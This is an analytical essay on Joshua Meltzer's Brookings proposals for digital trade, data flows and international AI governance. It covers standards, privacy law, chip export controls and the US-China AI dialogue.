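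### Standards work and a federal privacy law

Meltzer wants the United States to put more money and political effort into standards bodies and to coordinate with the EU and other allies within them. The aim is to choose standards for their technical quality and keep markets open. He also mentions a proposal for open 5G standards by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator. These standards would let a phone company combine radios from one supplier with software from another, which would make Huawei's complete package less appealing. Safaricom could benefit, since some of its Huawei equipment dates from 2007 and will need replacing.

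This is in some tension with Meltzer's praise for the American tradition of leaving standards to industry, with plenty of room to experiment. Paying for more engineers to attend meetings fits that tradition, but having officials decide which proposals American firms should support would not.

Meltzer's last major recommendation is a federal privacy law. The United States protects some kinds of data, such as health records, but has relied heavily on companies to regulate themselves. Meltzer argues that a federal law would ease European concerns and give other governments an American model that combines privacy with open data flows.

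The second reason is stronger. The EU court's main objection to Privacy Shield was that American intelligence agencies could reach Europeans' data and that Europeans had too little legal redress. A consumer privacy law that governed only companies wouldn't fix that. It might still improve the mood of negotiations, but Congress has struggled to pass one. The US still had no such law in July 2024, nearly four years after Meltzer's paper. Saeed (2024), in *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't*, blamed this partly on disagreement between the parties over how to rein in the big technology companies.

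### Washington drops its own rules

At the WTO talks in October 2023, the Biden administration stopped supporting free data flows, limits on localization and protection for source code. It also paused digital trade negotiations with a group of Indo-Pacific countries. Officials said they needed "policy space" to regulate technology companies, and some Democrats in Congress feared that trade deals would prevent future laws against monopolies or abuses of data.

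Saeed, a former American diplomat, replies that the exceptions in trade agreements already give governments that room to regulate. But a government that relies on an exception may have to defend its law before a trade panel, and legislators can't be sure in advance that it would win. The reversal, however, cost the administration influence at the WTO without fully freeing Congress to regulate, because the USMCA remained in force and contained much the same promises to Mexico and Canada.

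The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer had argued more generally for modest trade rules in *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy* (2021), because governments are still learning how to regulate data and strict international commitments could make mistakes hard to correct. Interoperability partly addresses this concern because it lets countries keep different privacy laws. A ban on localization is less flexible. Waiting to agree on rules also has a drawback, since a firm that builds a data centre to comply with a localization law then has a reason to defend the law.

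Cory called the reversal a victory for Beijing and reports that the WTO talks ended in July 2024 without meaningful American input on data flows. Meltzer's comments were milder. Xu (2025), in *Digital trade offers alternative amid tariff tensions*, an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that Meltzer said at a panel in April 2025 that US policy on digital trade had fluctuated and might shift again under President Trump.

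In 2025, as part of a wider trade agreement, Indonesia recognized the United States as having "adequate data protection", which opened a legal route for transferring personal data there, according to The Jakarta Post's *US-Indonesia trade deal concerns private data commercialization* (2025). Indonesia did so even though the United States had not passed the federal privacy law that Meltzer thought would reassure other countries. Bargaining power can evidently partly substitute for trust, at least in dealings with single countries. But Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that Washington can't easily ask countries to resist Chinese pressure while using tariffs to pressure them itself.

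In April 2026 Cory was still urging Congress to send American negotiators back to the WTO data talks and to pass the Digital Trade Promotion Act. The bipartisan Senate bill would write former US positions on data flows, localization and source code into law. This would make it harder for the US to reverse course again, but it couldn't force other countries to agree.

### Should American data flow to China?

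David Feith raised a different objection before the Senate Finance Committee in 2022. Meltzer's plan concentrates on keeping data moving, but Feith argued that data already moved far too freely to China. An American hospital, for instance, could share patients' genetic data with a Chinese company, and the federal government traditionally had no way to stop it on security grounds. China meanwhile kept its own data at home. Feith wanted more data trade with allies and less with China, and thought new agreements with allies would achieve little if China could still exploit the system's openness.

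The Brookings paper leaves a gap by not proposing limits on the data that leaves the United States for China. Such limits are compatible in principle with free data flows among allies, since a promise to let data flow to Japan doesn't oblige anyone to send it to China. But data that reaches an ally can travel onward unless the ally has its own limits. Feith therefore wanted the United States to restrict its own flows first and then encourage its partners to do the same. A federal privacy law could also help by reducing how much data companies collect and sell to anyone.

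The US government has since moved in Feith's direction. Executive Order 14117 and the Justice Department rule implementing it treat bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern" such as China as a national security matter. Cory supports the approach but notes that the US and China now both treat some personal data this way, and that other countries may come under pressure to choose sides. American diplomats can no longer argue that security is a poor reason to restrict data, though they can still argue that US limits are narrower than China's.

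### Pacts designed to weaken China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants to go much further. Its 2026 paper *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6* proposes binding agreements meant to strengthen allies' advanced industries and weaken China's. Members would trade very freely among themselves. In return, they would jointly limit Chinese imports and investment, coordinate their export controls, and share intelligence about Chinese commercial activity.

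ITIF argues that better rules won't change China's behaviour, because China joined the WTO in 2001 and then failed to keep many of its promises. This is a fair criticism of any plan that expects China to open up because other countries have agreed on good standards. It applies less to Meltzer's plan, which mainly tries to keep third countries open. ITIF also has a point that no single country can put enough pressure on China.

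But the proposal depends on allies accepting an aim much more hostile to China than Meltzer's. ITIF quotes a 2023 statement in which Canada and the EU called China "an important trade and economic partner", and it expects opposition in the US from both protectionists and free traders. Smaller countries would be even harder to persuade. Kenya's president, William Ruto, has said that his country is facing neither East nor West. ITIF says it doesn't want a complete break with China, but if its pacts covered digital services, they would push the internet closer to the split that Meltzer hopes to prevent.

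## Artificial intelligence in the competition between the United States and China

Meltzer's 2020 Brookings paper discusses AI mainly to explain why data matters. Enormous numbers of Chinese people shop, pay and talk online, producing data that developers can use to train AI systems. Meltzer also says that China's closed market helps its national champions. Together, these points suggest that Chinese AI firms have both plentiful data and protection from rivals, though Meltzer doesn't combine them into one argument about AI. He judged that China trailed the United States in AI overall at the time but led in particular uses, such as facial recognition.

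### Does more data make better AI?

The number of people online matters less than the kind of data they produce. A facial recognition system learns from pictures of faces, and a country with many cameras has plenty of those. Payment records can teach a bank's software to spot fraud. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text, and much of that text comes from public websites that developers in China and the United States can both copy. Records of what people in China buy do very little to teach such a model to write software.

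Computing power has become at least as important as data. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, cites a survey of 450 industry professionals in the United States and Europe, who named access to computing power, ahead of access to data, as the main obstacle to developing AI. The survey came from Run:ai, which sold software for managing AI chips and so had an interest in the answer. Meltzer's figures for the growth in computing are also inconsistent. At one point he gives tenfold growth every year for ten years, which would be a ten-billion-fold increase, but elsewhere he puts the growth since 2012 at hundreds of thousands of times. Even on the smaller figure, a lab without a large supply of advanced chips will struggle to train the best models, however many people use its apps.

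Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared. DeepSeek's engineers trained it largely by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. This method requires good problems and a lot of computing, but not data from a huge population of consumers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

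Skilled researchers matter too, and here China gained from openness. In the January 2023 Brookings working paper *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, Kerry, Meltzer and Sheehan describe how students, joint papers, conferences and American corporate labs in China connected the two countries until each was the other's largest partner in AI research. Research was open even where the market was closed, which complicates the idea that a closed market built Chinese AI. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence* also lists subsidies and the aggressive acquisition of foreign intellectual property alongside the restricted market, so it's hard to say how much protection contributed on its own.

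As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and the full gap may be wider because the American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. But China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meltzer's view that China trails overall has held up, although China's strengths now go well beyond facial recognition.

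Data and a protected market haven't been enough to put China ahead of the United States in AI. Data may still matter, since China might be further behind without its huge online population, and American limits on chip sales could be offsetting any advantage the data gives.

Open-weight models also fit poorly into Meltzer's account of digital trade. If a hospital in Brazil downloads a Chinese model for free and runs it on its own computers, statisticians record no Chinese export and no patient data has to cross a border. A data localization law wouldn't prevent this, and the Chinese state couldn't get the hospital's records from the developer, which never received them. China could still gain influence through the model's restrictions on the topics it covers, or because Brazilian engineers get used to building on Chinese technology.

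### What trade agreements could do for AI

In a written statement to a Senate Finance Committee panel on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meltzer set out a role for trade agreements in AI. That role covers access to data, technical standards from multistakeholder bodies (which include companies and civil society groups as well as governments), risk-based regulation, and joint research among like-minded countries.

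Suppose an American company makes software that looks for tumours in X-rays and sells it to a hospital in Auckland. Free data flows would let the company send scans to its engineers in Ohio, who could use them to improve the software. Shared standards would let it build one version for many countries. Risk-based regulation would mean strict checks on the tumour software and light ones on a program that books appointments. Joint research might help with rare cancers, where neither country has enough cases alone.

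American agreements already covered some issues relevant to AI, especially data flows, but none had commitments specific to AI. Meltzer contrasted them with Britain's agreements with the EU and New Zealand, and with the agreement between Australia and Singapore. The last is a digital economy agreement, a trade agreement that covers only digital matters and often provides no new market access. Meltzer wanted the United States to use such agreements to influence AI rules while other governments were still writing them.

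The omission probably did the United States little harm, because many of the AI commitments elsewhere are weak. Meltzer writes that Australia and Singapore agreed to share research and collaborate on ways of governing AI, and that members of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, another digital-only pact, agreed to "endeavor" to promote ethical frameworks. A government could do very little and still comply. The stronger commitments, on data flows and source code, were already in the USMCA.

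Patrick Woodall of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the largest American union federation, objected to those stronger promises. He told the senators that governments must be able to examine the source code and algorithms that companies use to hire, monitor and fire workers. The USMCA lets a regulator demand code for a specific investigation, which should cover a complaint that a hiring program discriminated. It's less clear that a government could make every developer hand over code before selling anything. Much like Shaffer, Woodall worried that trade deals would fix the limits too early.

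Meltzer also told the committee that China was both a chief collaborator of the United States in AI research and a competitor, and the research ties described above support this. There is less support for Meltzer's claim that China was exporting its model of AI regulation to the Indo-Pacific and beyond. The prepared statement names no country that had adopted the model, and Meltzer's later work suggests that few had. In a paper for the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade in Asia, Meltzer wrote in early 2024 that Asian governments were mostly choosing policies and guidance over AI-specific laws, citing Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Japan. China, by contrast, was already regulating algorithms directly in 2022. It was promoting its ideas through the Digital Silk Road and its Global AI Governance Initiative, but other governments seem to have been slow to copy them.

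### The 2023 proposals

The November 2023 report turns the testimony's short list into a long one. It deals with foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Meltzer proposes commitments for trade agreements and for discussion in bodies such as the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. These are some of the main ones:

| Aim | Commitments Meltzer proposes |
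|---|---|
| Wider access to computing power and data | Lower barriers to hardware, data and cloud computing |
| Less discrimination and toxic output | Adopt privacy rules and recognised ethical principles; accept each other's AI audits |
| Security and privacy | Write the OECD's principles on government access to personal data into trade agreements |
| Less misinformation | Look for ways to cooperate; adopt the G7's code of conduct for AI developers |
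| Measuring risk | Base AI rules on risk assessments; adopt a US framework for managing AI risk |
| Copyright | Share news of changes in national law |

IBM and Google's charitable arm help fund the Brookings program behind the report, and both companies would gain from lower barriers to cloud computing. The proposals may still be right, and Meltzer gives independent reasons for several of them. For instance, existing WTO rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but only for goods. The requirement therefore covers tumour-detection software built into an X-ray machine, but not the same software when a hospital uses it over the internet. Meltzer would extend the requirement to services, which seems sensible given how many people use AI online.

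The risk assessments, which Meltzer borrows from the WTO's food safety rules as he did for cybersecurity, are harder to carry out. A food inspector can measure the pesticide on an apple, but Meltzer admits that a company building a foundation model may not know what its customers will use it for. Assessing the tumour software is feasible because it has one use, but an assessment of the general model it is built on would have to cover uses as different as homework and hacking.

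Audits may also conflict with the protection of source code. Meltzer wants countries to accept each other's audits so that companies don't have to repeat them in every market. He also supports commitments not to demand source code as a condition of market entry. A serious audit, however, might need access to the model and its training data. Independent auditors could examine these under confidentiality rules without giving them to a government, but negotiators would have to write the distinction between auditor and government access into the agreement.

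Meltzer explains that the existing international standard on AI risk helps an organisation check its systems against its own standards, while the EU's AI Act is meant to protect people's fundamental rights. European standards bodies might therefore write their own version. Meltzer would require them to explain why and let outsiders comment. This could expose protectionism, but it wouldn't resolve a real disagreement about what the rules are for.

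The report also leaves out much of what people fear most about AI. Meltzer sets aside its military uses and alignment (making an AI system's goals match human ones) because other forums deal with them. He calls the question of how to involve China clearly important but "beyond the scope of this paper". That is a large gap when China makes the best open-weight models. The G7 code doesn't bind a developer in Hangzhou, and a hospital in Jakarta can download that developer's model without anyone's permission. Governments that signed Meltzer's commitments could still regulate how their own hospitals used it.

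### Governing AI through many bodies

The Hinrich Foundation paper is mainly about who should write the rules for AI. Meltzer prefers a distributed approach, in which different groups of countries work on different problems and revise their rules as they learn. Some people have instead proposed a single world body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But AI has far more uses than nuclear power, a few private companies build the leading models, and the technology changes faster than a large international organisation can negotiate. Meltzer also expects rivalry with China to limit what the UN can agree on.

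Meltzer uses the G7 code as an example of how this can work. In July 2023 the White House persuaded large technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, and by the end of October the G7 had turned them into an international code. UN treaties take longer, but the G7 could move quickly partly because the code is voluntary and imposes few demands. In his 2023 report, Meltzer concedes other drawbacks, including duplicated work and the exclusion of some governments.

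Meltzer advanced these ideas through the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), which he was co-leading in 2022. Brookings runs it with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. Officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States meet with outside experts at the forum. The Chinese government doesn't take part, but participants have discussed China at length.

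The 2023 working paper by Kerry, Meltzer and Sheehan came out of those discussions. It recommends weighing the risks and benefits of each kind of research cooperation with China. Under that approach, a joint project on crop diseases might continue, while one on tracking people through crowds would stop. The paper says that "Business as usual with China is unsustainable" (quoted in Science|Business, *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links*), but that ending cooperation completely often won't be the right answer. Some European experts told Science|Business they doubted that reducing ties was the best way to avoid depending on Chinese technology.

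FCAI takes a gloomier view in its more recent briefing for a July 2026 meeting, which Brookings published as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The briefing is by Tanner, Kerry, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, not Meltzer.

### Chip export controls

The United States has relied heavily on export controls. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also barred American engineers from helping China develop such chips. The reasoning is that chips are easier to control than data or ideas, because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

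Export controls depend on allies. Kerry, Meltzer and Sheehan call Japan and Korea critical, and note that Washington can force foreign companies to comply only while they need American technology. Washington would lose this leverage if manufacturers designed that technology out of their products. China's current lag is not good evidence that the controls work, because Meltzer already wrote that China was behind in 2020, two years before the controls began.

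Meltzer describes the controls in the 2023 report as part of a geopolitical rivalry that is reducing trade, but he doesn't say whether they are a good idea, and he doesn't appear to have taken a clear position elsewhere. His proposals make the question hard to avoid, because if allies lower barriers to cloud computing, a Chinese company that isn't allowed to buy certain chips could rent them in a third country. The allies would then need common rules on who may rent the chips, so the trade agreement would have to cover security policy.

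### If neither side can win

In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of short forecasts, the China specialist Ryan Hass expects neither country to gain a decisive edge. The small gap between their models and the difference in their goals are good reasons to agree. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. A country could be behind in the most capable models and ahead in getting AI into factories.

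A lead of a few months could still be decisive in some circumstances. A country might find serious weaknesses in its rival's computer networks before the rival could fix them, or use its AI to speed up its AI research and pull further ahead. Meltzer doesn't seem to have addressed Hass's forecast, but his plan fits it fairly well, because common standards and open markets would be worth having even if nobody won.

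### Talking to China directly

Hass's forecast also strengthens the case for talks, since two countries that will both have powerful AI for a long time share an interest in preventing accidents. Meltzer writes in the Hinrich paper that the West should look for ways to cooperate with China on AI governance, starting with narrow issues where their interests align, such as the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

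In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander explain that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce this restraint, because each already favoured it for its own reasons. They suggest this as a model for further understandings. It avoids the need to check whether the other side is complying, but it works only for restraint that both sides already want.

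Talks can also fail for more ordinary reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander call a May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva "a mismatch" and say the two governments need to settle, among other things, who takes part. Another question is whether to link the talks to chip controls. If Washington offers chips in return for safety promises, it gives up an advantage for commitments that are hard to verify, but Beijing may have less reason to stay if Washington refuses to discuss chips at all.

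The two governments have gone further since Meltzer wrote. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Tsinghua University's CISS, 2026). At a summit in Washington that September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. Wu (2026), in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

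Meltzer doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the new dialogue. An incident channel is the sort of narrow step he recommended. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, for example, US officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before anyone treated it as an attack, though the Chinese side would still have to decide whether to believe them.
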